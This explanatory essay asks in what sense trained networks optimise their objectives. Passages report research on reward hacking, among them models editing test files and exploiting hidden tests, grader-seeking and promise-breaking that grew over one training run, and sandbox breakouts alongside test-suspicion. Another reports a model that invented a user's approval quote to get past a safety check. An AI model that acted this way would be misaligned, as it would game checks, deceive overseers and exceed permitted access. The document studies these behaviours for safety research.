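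They also tested whether the implicit reward is worse because the same model has to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, which is much easier than finding one. On new examples, the implicit reward was right 99.3 per cent of the time, slightly more than the explicit reward's 98.0, but the model never produced a correct route. This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model's. If a right answer's probability rises from one in a trillion to three in a trillion while a wrong answer's stays the same, the right answer gets the higher reward, but the model will still almost never write it.

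These results don't contradict the theorem of Rafailov and colleagues. The theorem guarantees that some reward fits the model, but not that this reward will match people's judgments of new answers. The implicit reward did better than the explicit one when models trained on chat scored answers in mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues don't fully explain why.

### Teaching probabilities to predict success

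A value function also has to score unfinished answers. An earlier method trained the implicit reward of a whole solution to predict whether its final answer was right, and used the running total of that reward as the value of a partial solution. But as in VIMPO, the training constrains only the final total, so much of that total could come from formatting that happens to correlate with right answers.

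Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, instead train the score of every partial solution. After t tokens, the score is

(β / t) × sum over those tokens of log(π / π_ref)

Training raises this score at every point in a solution that reached the right answer and lowers it at every point in one that failed. If a solution has nine good steps and one bad one, training lowers the score at all ten. But other solutions with similar first steps will succeed, so over many examples the score should reflect how often a given beginning leads to success. This is the Monte Carlo method of estimating values, with a language model's probabilities as the approximator.

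The change helped most at finding errors in mathematical reasoning. On a standard test of this skill, the score rose from 25.4 to 39.1 out of 100 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 42.2 to 45.6 for one with 8 billion. A strong explicit reward model scored about the same, at 38.2 and 45.3. When Gao and colleagues added the new scores to GRPO, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 14.5 to 16.3 per cent for the smaller model and from 33.5 to 36.3 per cent for the larger one. For two Llama models, the gains were only 0.5 and 0.1 points.

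The scores rank partial solutions but are not exact probabilities of success. They also depend on which policy finishes the solution, so Gao and colleagues retrain the scoring model as the policy changes.

Hong, Dragan and Levine train a language model's token probabilities to represent Q-values. Their method, Q-SFT, uses the usual next-token loss but weights each token by an estimate of the return that follows it, scaled from 0 to 1. The remaining weight goes to the other tokens. A token's probability then becomes roughly its frequency in the data multiplied by its value, whereas if every weight were 1, the model would learn only the frequency.

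For example, suppose one reply appears in half of the recorded conversations and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while another appears in a tenth of them and always succeeds. The learned probabilities are near 0.4 and 0.1, so the common reply still looks better, but dividing each probability by the reply's frequency recovers the values, 0.8 and 1. The method does this division when it computes the value of the next state. Hong and colleagues prove that, apart from actions with very low values, the learned probability lies between the true Q-value and the Q-value multiplied by the frequency.

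Both methods show that a language model's probabilities can represent a value function for a chosen task, but only after the model has been trained to do so. Gao and colleagues' system uses one model to produce the values and another to write the answers.

### Estimates inside the network

A model could also contain information about its chances of success that doesn't show in its logits. Researchers look for it by training a small extra output, often called a probe, on the network's internal activations. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models with an extra output to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of questions, but the probabilities were less reliable on new kinds. In 2025 Anqi Zhang and colleagues trained probes on models that reason at length before answering. The probes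 could be used to predict whether an intermediate answer was right and, to some extent, to do so before the model had finished writing it. Stopping the reasoning once a probe gave a high enough probability that the answer was right reduced the number of tokens by 24 per cent without reducing accuracy.

This is better evidence for something like a value function than the mapping from logits to rewards is, because the probes predict an outcome that somebody else defined, and their predictions could have been wrong. The explicit reward models in Razin and colleagues' experiments also compute their scores from internal activations, and they handled paraphrases much better than the token probabilities did.

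But a probe is a new component that learns from labelled examples. It may be able to predict success from the activations even if the model never combines that information into an estimate, or never uses one to choose a token. A probe might also rely on signs that a question is easy, as the critics in VinePPO may have done. To show that a model uses such an estimate, researchers would have to change the activations that carry it and check that the model's choices change as predicted. For example, the model might abandon an approach when they lower the estimate.

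## Whether trained systems pursue what they were trained on

A model could estimate its chances of success accurately without trying to succeed. This difference is easy to miss because "optimise" can describe either the training or the finished system. Training optimises by using gradient descent to search for parameters with a low loss or a high average reward. A finished system optimises only if, while it runs, it compares possible actions or outcomes and picks those that score best by some standard.

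Gradient descent found the battery line by optimising, but the line doesn't compare options. AlphaZero does compare moves, because engineers built a search procedure around its network. A language model has no built-in search. Its network might have learned to search, since looking ahead would help with many of its training texts and tasks, but training doesn't guarantee this. Even if the network does search, it doesn't have to judge the results by the training loss.

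### Turner's argument about reward

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner published an essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Offered either the pleasure of eating pizza or the pizza itself, a reward optimizer would take the pleasure. Turner argues that policy-gradient methods such as PPO will not generally produce agents like this:

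1. Reward changes parameters. In the policy gradient, it only scales an update, and the policy need not receive it as an input or represent it at all.
2. Each update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's routines for recognising rubbish and picking it up.
3. Training can strengthen the pursuit of reward only if thoughts about reward already influence what the agent does. A new robot has no such thoughts, so the rubbish routines develop first.
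4. A robot that has come to aim at tidy rooms has a reason to leave the button alone. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

Turner argues that training selects for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for pursuing reward itself, so a policy that earns a lot of reward may not aim at it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people care more about food and friends. Some theorems guarantee that an agent ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that it keeps trying every action in every state. Without that exploration, an agent may never learn to pursue a reward, just as a person who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted to it.

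The first step is a fact about the algorithm. The third is the weakest when the agent is a language model, because text about rewards, graders and AI systems that chase high scores is common in pretraining data. A model can therefore produce reasoning about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and training can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner has conceded this point and now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one.

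Other critics object to the argument's scope. A forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* summarises a dispute between Turner and the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Systems that plan are the clearest candidates for algorithms of this kind. But even AlphaZero's search mostly maximises the network's estimate of the reward, because it uses the true result only when it reaches the end of a game.

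### Optimal behaviour on the training data

Davis made a similar point about losses when he denied that a network should contain a copy of its loss function. A reader replied that we can still infer something about the network's behaviour from its training. We can think of the loss and the training data as an environment that presents inputs and assigns a penalty to each answer. A network with the lowest possible loss does as well on those inputs as an agent that cared only about the penalty.

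This is more informative than the observation that every policy is optimal for some reward, because the engineers chose the loss before anyone saw the behaviour. But it covers only the training data, and only in the ideal case where training reaches the minimum. Suppose every rewarded object in training is both red and round. A network that reaches for red things and one that reaches for round things will have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine whether a trained network will reach for a red cube. To find out, researchers have to test systems in situations where the possible targets would lead to different behaviour.

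### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with PPO on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The researchers then put it in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

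An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the raw score can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A program that only cycled through rightward moves and jumps got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The reward was what the designers intended, and the agent did well on it throughout training. But reaching the coin and going right earned the same reward in the training levels, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents went after the coin much more reliably when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. This is surprising, because an agent that ignored the coin but hit it by accident in about half of the random levels would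 miss the reward in only about 1 per cent of all levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

Varying the goal's position during training worked less easily in a maze game, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Agents that had always found the cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained with the cheese at different positions around the corner also relied on location, unless the cheese had been spread over quite a large region. In another version, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Neither choice was wrong, because the training reward was the same whether the agent followed colour or shape.

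PPO also trains a critic, which is a value function. Langosco and colleagues tested the CoinRun critic on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. Its values were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall at the end permeable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy had therefore learned something different from both the reward and the value function that guided its training.

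A habit of running right may not count as a goal. Langosco and colleagues judge whether a system has a goal by how well that assumption predicts its behaviour. They compare two explanations of a recorded path, that the system is heading for some target and that it is following a fixed rule with no target. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably went to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed by this measure, while a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of 0.07. The test describes only behaviour, and the researchers say their results don't show that a network searches internally for ways to reach a goal.

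### What reward hacking shows

The CoinRun agent scored badly on the reward it was trained on once the coin moved. In reward hacking, by contrast, a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, for example by editing the tests meant to check its code. This shows that the reward was flawed but not what the system was aiming at, because the system may have learned either one narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, or a general tendency to look for whatever the grader checks.

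Reward hacking remains common in advanced models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an evaluation by the testing organisation METR of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's intermediate submissions contained hidden exploits that revealed information about a secret set of tests. Its cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for a public model on that test setup.

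Developers also reward bad behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some computer-use training tasks rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials. Related cheating then appeared in tasks outside the training. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs. Turner's second step predicts the cheating, since training strengthens whatever earned the reward, but so does the hypothesis that the model had learned to pursue reward.

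Turner argues that nearly all the reward hacking seen so far consists of unintended solutions to tasks, not attempts to control the reward signal. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers tried to lead a model step by step toward rewriting its reward function, and the model rewrote it in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. But a model could pursue its grader's approval without tampering with the code that delivers it.

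### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that aims to please its grader and a model that aims to do what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Asking a model to choose between the two aims does little to show which kind it is, because it may recognise the test. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that answer.

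Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measurement is

gap = rate of style A when graders prefer A and users prefer B − rate of style A when graders prefer B and users prefer A

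A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The two preferences must be opposed because a model that learns only what graders like may reasonably infer that users like it too. In early trials without the opposing preference, the method couldn't show whose preference a model was following.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader.

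They then studied four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader when it conflicted with users, leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the later models were just better at absorbing the documents.

In a test of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then couldn't finish its coding task without that tool.

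| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late. The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded honesty produced the larger change.

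This comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because the late model usually gave up the task when it believed the grader wanted something else. However, documents about honesty may make any model more honest, and the early model's rate fell well below its starting point in both conditions. The method can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The model also did not interfere with the reward signal.

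Højmark and colleagues also tested whether learning to reward hack makes models follow a grader's preferences more broadly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models with reinforcement learning, and both had learned to cheat by editing test files. The researchers measured how closely each model's coding style followed the grader's supposed preference. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap was 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training seems to have taught at least gpt-oss-120b more than that one way of cheating.

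The evidence that this tendency grows during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. A null result would also be hard to interpret, since the models sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task. Still, this is stronger evidence than a model's written remarks about graders, because it shows that behaviour changes when the belief changes.

### Representations of the grader inside Claude

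Researchers can also intervene on a network's activations directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same parameters, describes an experiment of this kind on another version of the model. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each coding transcript, used a tool to turn internal activations into short verbal descriptions, and looked for descriptions that mentioned a grader. Most of these mentioned only that a grader existed, but some suggested that the model was working out how to satisfy it. The model rarely wrote any of this down.

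Such signs became more common as training went on, mainly in tasks graded by another model that was at high risk of being exploited. The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, so the researchers checked it with a simpler method. They compared activations for "The Assistant is writing code" with those for similar sentences that mentioned grading, and the difference gave a direction in the network associated with graders. Transcripts the tool had flagged also scored higher along this direction.

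Next the researchers pushed the model's activations away from that direction while it worked. The model became less likely to present small decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or announce that it was following instructions. Its reward also fell. This is good evidence that the network represents its grader and that the representation affects its behaviour, so Turner's point that a policy need not represent reward doesn't settle the question for this network. But suppressing the representation mainly affected presentation, and the researchers saw no large increase in harmful behaviour.

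The researchers found few signs of grader awareness in transcripts of real work inside the company, so a habit that depends on it might weaken once training ends. But when they rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the same habits became rarer although grader awareness fell only modestly. Something else about the original prompts must also have encouraged these habits.

Tests of newer models face a related difficulty, because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put models in a deliberately weak sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of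 the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. It may have broken out less because it is less inclined to, or partly because it recognised the test. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### What the phrase means for a deployed model

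A deployed language model usually has fixed parameters and receives no loss or reward, so "optimises a cost" can't literally describe what it is doing. The phrase can describe how the model was trained, and it supports the prediction that the model will tend to score well on inputs like those in its training, to the extent that training succeeded. It fits AlphaZero better because AlphaZero searches over moves as it plays, but the CoinRun critic shows that the learned values guiding such a search can track something other than the reward.

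We can't predict, just from knowing that a model pursues what it was trained on, what it will do when its training objective and a close substitute would lead to different actions. In one case from Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use of Fable 5.1, the model was trying to delete something to free up computing power, and a safety check required the user's explicit approval. The model supplied a made-up quotation from the user. Anthropic found that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses, and judged that it did so to serve the user's task rather than an independent goal. No reward was on offer. Either a learned drive to finish tasks or a habit of satisfying whatever check stands in the way would explain the behaviour.

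Claims about what a model pursues need evidence from the model itself and need to specify the situations they cover. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model over a given range of inputs, since the same model may attend to its grader in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. A model may not have the same objective in every situation, even if all of its training optimized a single number.

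## What the description leaves out

Two networks can have the same design and loss but differ greatly in what they can do. The description "a function approximator trained to minimise a cost" fits both equally well, so the difference must come from something it leaves out, and the most obvious candidate is the training data.

### Data

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained small transformers to say whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd number of ones. As with sparse parity, learning to answer in one step is extremely hard. Some training examples gave only the string and the answer. Others also showed the working, a running answer updated after each bit, which makes every step easy. The network, the loss and the number of examples were the same in every run, and only the share of worked examples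 changed. The threshold for learning the task was about one third. When 75 per cent of the examples showed the working, the model soon answered every new string correctly. When 25 per cent did, its answers were still no better than chance after nearly 13 million examples.

A short calculation explains the threshold. Suppose a share p of the examples show the working, which always starts by copying the first bit. The model can't predict the short answers, so to the model they are coin tosses, and half of them also happen to match the first bit. Once the model has written that bit, the probability that more working follows is

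p / [p + (1 − p)/2] = 2p / (1 + p)

This is above one half only if p is above one third. A model that always picks the most probable token will therefore stop after one token if p is 0.25 and write out the working if p is 0.4.

The failing model's loss was nearly as low as was feasible. When the researchers sampled from its probabilities instead of taking the top choice, it wrote out the working a quarter of the time, the same share as in the data, and those answers were right.

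The description can easily be extended to cover data, since the loss is computed from data. But the successful and failed runs used the same loss formula, so no one could have distinguished them by knowing the formula.

### Models of the world

Networks can also differ in what they represent internally. Researchers often ask whether a network has a "world model", but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says the term's meaning remains "surprisingly ambiguous". Some use it to mean a representation of the current situation, and others the ability to predict what an action will lead to.

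The best-known example of the first kind is Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves in the board game Othello. The model saw only lists of squares, never the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the rate was still 0.02 per cent when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it.

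A probe on the model's activations classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations so that the probe's output showed a flipped disc, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so the model was using the representation. They needed a nonlinear probe to read the board, but *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) notes that Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a closely related representation that is linear.

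Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) warned in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that legal moves are weak evidence of a good internal model. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that picked columns at random, without any information about the board, would make legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

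In their main test, they trained transformers on routes between Manhattan intersections, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. But when the researchers forced a detour on 1 per cent of its turns, only about two thirds of its routes were valid, and with detours on 10 per cent, fewer than one in ten were. Another model, trained on random walks through the city, handled detours much better, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes still contained impossible streets and flyovers. They concluded that the models' internal maps were incoherent.

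That conclusion now looks wrong for the random-walk model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify the taxi's position from the model's activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection, the model's next turn suited the new position in 93 per cent of test cases, against 8 per cent for edits that used random intersections. The model has a good map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. It stores about 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long trips unlike those in its training, the signal for the true position weakens until the pattern for another intersection can override it. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

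The older reading is still in circulation. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* cites the nonsensical map as evidence against world models in next-token predictors. It does seem to hold for the other models. By Beckmann and colleagues' measure, only 12.7 per cent of intersections were identifiable in the shortest-route model, so the model that gave near-perfect directions had a much worse map than the one that wandered. (Vafa and colleagues' own probe found the current intersection in 91 per cent of cases in that model, so it does track its position to some extent.)

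A third model had the same network and loss as the random-walk model but learned from slightly varied shortest routes. Only 17.1 per cent of its intersections were identifiable, and it completed 0.2 per cent of trips in a severe detour test, compared with 63.1 per cent for the random-walk model. Random walks cover many more combinations of streets, which probably helps, but the random-walk model also had nearly three times as much training data.

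### When an agent must have a world model

These experiments show that some networks contain world models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that certain agents must have one. These agents are given a goal made of several subgoals, such as "reach the charger, then the kitchen", and act to achieve it. Their world model is of the second kind, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state.

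The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens with probability 0.3 when a cleaning robot pushes it, and closes again afterwards. We tell the robot to push the door 100 times and achieve either of two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. Each goal also requires a different first action, so the robot's first move reveals which one it is pursuing. If k is 20, a competent robot chooses "more than 20", and if k is 40, it chooses "at most 40". It switches when k is about 30, so we can infer from its behavior alone that the probability is about 0.3.

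Real agents are imperfect, so the theorem allows for mistakes. If the agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to n subgoals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, then we can estimate every probability P in its environment with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 201, the error is at most about 0.05. Agents that handle longer goals must contain more accurate models. An agent whose goals all concern the next step needs no such model. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, and that doesn't reveal how likely the action is to work.

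Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The original theorem covers agents that never act at random, in finite environments they can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act randomly and see only part of their environment, and assumes the agent is competent at fewer goals. Neither proof shows that an agent uses its model to plan, because a huge table listing the right action for every goal would also contain the probabilities in this sense.

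A map inside a network is part of the function the network computes, so none of this contradicts the common description. But all three Manhattan models are function approximators that minimise the same kind of loss, and only one has a good map. We can infer more from the theorem than from the common description because the theorem's premise is about what an agent can achieve rather than how somebody built it.

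### Computation at use

A standard language model does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the choice. In a Sudoku, the first empty cell might allow either a 1 or a 3, and the player can't tell which is right until they work out that a later cell must be the 3. A model that fills in the cells in order has to choose a digit for the first cell before it reaches the later one.

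Writing out intermediate steps is one remedy. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) tried another in *Thinking into the Future*. Before choosing a token, their model feeds its internal results back into itself for several steps, which are trained to predict later tokens. Accuracy on full 9 × 9 Sudokus rose from 12.5 to 35.5 per cent. It stayed at 12.5 for a comparison model that got extra computation from blank tokens but was not trained to look ahead, so extra computation alone did not produce the gain. On easy 4 × 4 puzzles, blank tokens raised accuracy from 78 to 86 per cent, and looking ahead raised it to 93.5.

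Developers can also put the network inside a larger procedure, as AlphaZero does with its search. The simplest procedure is to try repeatedly. If a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of 50 attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent. With a proof checker to pick out the correct attempt, the system almost always solves the problem, even though the network's parameters have not changed. Real attempts often share the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller, and without a reliable checker somebody still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones.

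In a team of agents, a program starts many copies of a model, gives them different parts of a job, and passes results between them. One copy might write code while another looks for errors in it. The copies can have identical parameters, but the team can keep shared files, run tools and work on many parts at once.

The whole procedure turns a task into a result, so we can also call it a function. But it is a different function from the network's, and the network's training loss does not measure how well the procedure works. Developers can train a model on the results of the whole procedure, as reinforcement learning on written reasoning already does for a single model. Without such training, a claim about what "the system" minimises applies only to one of its parts.

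### Learning within the context window

A language model can also learn from its input while its parameters stay fixed. Suppose we give it the robot's three battery trips as text and ask about a trip of 40 metres. The line that gradient descent fitted earlier predicts about 7.3 per cent. A language model might give a similar answer, but it computes it in an ordinary pass through the network, with no gradient descent on the three trips. Its answer would change if the text described three other trips.

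In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts of this form, each built from a new random linear function of 20 inputs. Given examples of functions it had never seen, the trained model made predictions about as accurate as those of least squares, so its parameters encoded a method for fitting linear functions rather than any particular function.

The description covers this case surprisingly well. A learning method takes in examples and a question and gives a prediction, so it is itself a function, and a network can approximate it. But "training" now refers to gradient descent's one-time search for a learning method. That method then learns whenever somebody supplies examples, so a model with fixed parameters can still pick up a new task.

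In-context learning is limited by how much text the model can take in, and the model loses what it learned when the text is gone. Beckmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and colleagues, who found that models can form representations from their context and then fail to apply them when needed.

### Learning after training

A lasting change requires changing the parameters, which developers normally stop doing before they release a model. A system that kept learning might forget old skills as it learned new ones (catastrophic forgetting) or gradually lose the ability to learn anything new (loss of plasticity).

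*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) used ImageNet photographs to demonstrate the second problem. A network learned to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, then another two, and so on for thousands of tasks of similar difficulty. On the early tasks it got up to 88 per cent of new pictures right. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear model, or worse.

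This loss can occur even without new tasks. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO on a floor that never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become almost inactive. Dohare and colleagues prevented the loss with a method that repeatedly resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. A penalty on large parameters, a much older technique, also helped in many cases.

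Those networks were small by current standards. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens each time, over and over. At intervals they tested how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. At first, practice with other languages usually helped. Eventually every model got slower at learning Vietnamese, though the effect was fairly small. The number of language blocks before the decline began was roughly

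T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The formula puts the start of the decline at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These are long extrapolations, but they fit earlier evidence that 1-billion-parameter models become harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent sign of this at 2 trillion.

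By this formula, a model ten times larger lasts only about 6.7 times longer. If developers increase the training data in proportion to model size, larger models will reach the decline after a smaller fraction of their training. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all eight languages from the start, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured several possible causes inside the networks, including inactive units and growing parameters, but none fully explained the decline.

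Continual learning already works in narrower settings. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested it on data from Bosch. The models, which predict machine maintenance, had to adapt to 25 product configurations over five years. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with alternatives like ordinary further training or a separate model for each configuration.

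For language models, progress in late 2026 is real but limited. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology that adds knowledge of recent events to a trained model. A second language model turns the new facts into articles and practice questions, and the first model trains on them. In tests on invented events, a Llama 3.1 model trained this way answered 73.67 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 63.32 per cent for one of the best rival methods. It was less reliable on exact figures, such as wind speeds, where a database lookup still worked better. The researchers have not tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

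The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited some of its own parameters by writing code, without gradient descent. Its best edit raised accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But the model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions reported under the main set-up. Every session also started from the original parameters, so the improvements did not build on one another.

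Continual learning is harder to fit into the common description than data or world models are. "Minimising a cost" suggests a fixed target and an end point, but a system that learns throughout its use has neither. We could define the cost as the sum of all the system's future errors, including those on tasks that don't exist yet, but nobody can compute that sum during training. The loss that engineers do compute measures only how well the network does its present task, so it can be low even in a network that has become worse at learning.

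### Exploration

In reinforcement learning, the agent also influences which data it sees. Dohare and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate how well a system learns from how well it gathers informative data.

The combination lock from the research on Q-learning shows how much the second ability matters. Suppose the lock has 20 states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent forward, the other sends it back to the start, and the only reward is at the end. An agent that acts at random needs about a million attempts, on average, to get there. Until it does, every reward it has seen is zero, so a value function that outputs 0 for every state has zero loss even though the agent has learned nothing. An agent that remembers which actions sent it back, and tries the other one next time, succeeds within 21 attempts. Real environments are rarely this simple, and a common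 remedy is to give the agent a bonus for reaching states it has seldom visited.

Language models explore by sampling different answers, and pretraining largely determines what they try. For example, the model that had seen 25 per cent worked examples of the 50-bit problem wrote out the working in a quarter of its sampled answers and got those right. It guessed the rest and got half of them right. Overall, 62.5 per cent of its answers were right, and 40 per cent of those right answers showed the working. If it then trains only on its right answers until it matches their mix, it will write out the working 40 per cent of the time. That is above the threshold of one third, so writing out the working also becomes its top choice. Tsilivis and colleagues saw improvement at about this speed in practice. After reinforcement learning on relatively few samples, accuracy rose from chance to 100 per cent,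 and the typical answer grew from 1 token to 50.

Each such round doubles the odds that the model works out the answer rather than guessing. A model that started with 1 per cent worked examples would pass the threshold after six rounds. If it had seen none, doubling would have no effect, and it would have to find the method by chance.

In theory, states and values can fully describe exploration. If the state includes everything the agent has learned so far, then an action that brings useful information leads to a state with a higher value, and the best policy explores exactly as much as it should. The difficulty is that this creates many more states. The lock itself has only 20, but there are about 2 million combinations of what an agent might have learned about it.

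## What "general intelligence" and "paradigm" mean

We can't check a forecast that present methods will lead to general intelligence without knowing what would count as success. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI (artificial general intelligence) had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The consultancy Forrester published a definition in 2025, and its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra barely meets it. Researchers have proposed more exact definitions, but the same systems qualify under some and not others.

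### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared dozens of definitions and summarised the common core as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of an agent with policy π is

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

An environment is any computable rule that determines what the agent observes and what rewards it gets. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which by assumption never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about 0.001, and one that takes 20 has about 0.000001.

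V is a value function in the usual reinforcement learning sense, except that it has no discount factor. Legg and Hutter left discounting out because it limits how far ahead an agent has reason to look. With γ = 0.95, the horizon is about 20 steps, and some tasks need a longer one.

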